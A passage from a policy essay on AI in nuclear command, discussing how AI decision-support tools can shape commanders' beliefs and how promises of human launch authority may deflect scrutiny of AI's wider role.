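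The most useful combination for now would probably be a published list of critical actions, a ban on spending where legislatures have real power, and a promise not to interfere with other countries' command systems. Most of these would give outsiders something to read or detect, but none would reveal a well-hidden launcher in a country without a free press or an independent legislature.

### How a kept promise could become an excuse

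Even perfect verification of the launch decision might leave most of the danger in place. Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, warned that the gravest risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes "what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons. He also worries about "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than ordinary automation bias. If AI has selected the reports, written the summaries and ranked the options, even a careful officer may have no independent information to check a machine's answer against.

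The promise that a human will make the final decision can make AI's role in nuclear warnings harder to discuss. When a reporter asks whether AI is shaping those warnings, a spokesman can reply that a human will always decide whether to launch. The reply is true and sounds reassuring, but it doesn't answer the question. Strategic Command already tells Congress that AI is integral to its mission and assures audiences that AI will not replace people in key decisions. Both statements can be accurate, but the second may reduce the pressure to explain the first.

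Many specialists share the concern. A few days before the Lima meeting, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argued that none of the main diplomatic efforts adequately addressed AI decision-support tools. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* reports a similar concern among its advisers about relying on a human in the loop.

There is little evidence that the promises have caused armed forces to use more AI. They wanted it before 2022 because it helps them process information quickly, and they would presumably want it without any promise. The order of events also counts against the idea that narrow promises crowd out broad ones. The United States, Britain and France began with the broad wording about informing and executing decisions, and the narrower Lima sentence came two years later. After Lima, France recalled the broad wording,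 and the United States repeated most of it in 2026.

Using AI before the decision is not always a loophole. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with a few minutes to decide could weigh the military effects and civilian deaths of different options more carefully with an AI tool than he can today. That is a good reason to let leaders use such tools, provided that they have practised with them, know their weaknesses and can get a second opinion that does not come from the same software. There is little reason in this argument to keep secret whether those conditions are met.

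The worry is therefore a reason to ask more questions about the promise, not to abandon it. Whenever officials give an assurance about the launch decision, legislators could ask which AI tools produced the conclusions of the last warning exercise, and whether anyone reached a judgement without them. A government could answer in general terms without helping an enemy. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards, and these questions would be a modest start. If officials kept responding only that a human makes the final decision, the promise would have become an excuse, even though nobody had broken it.
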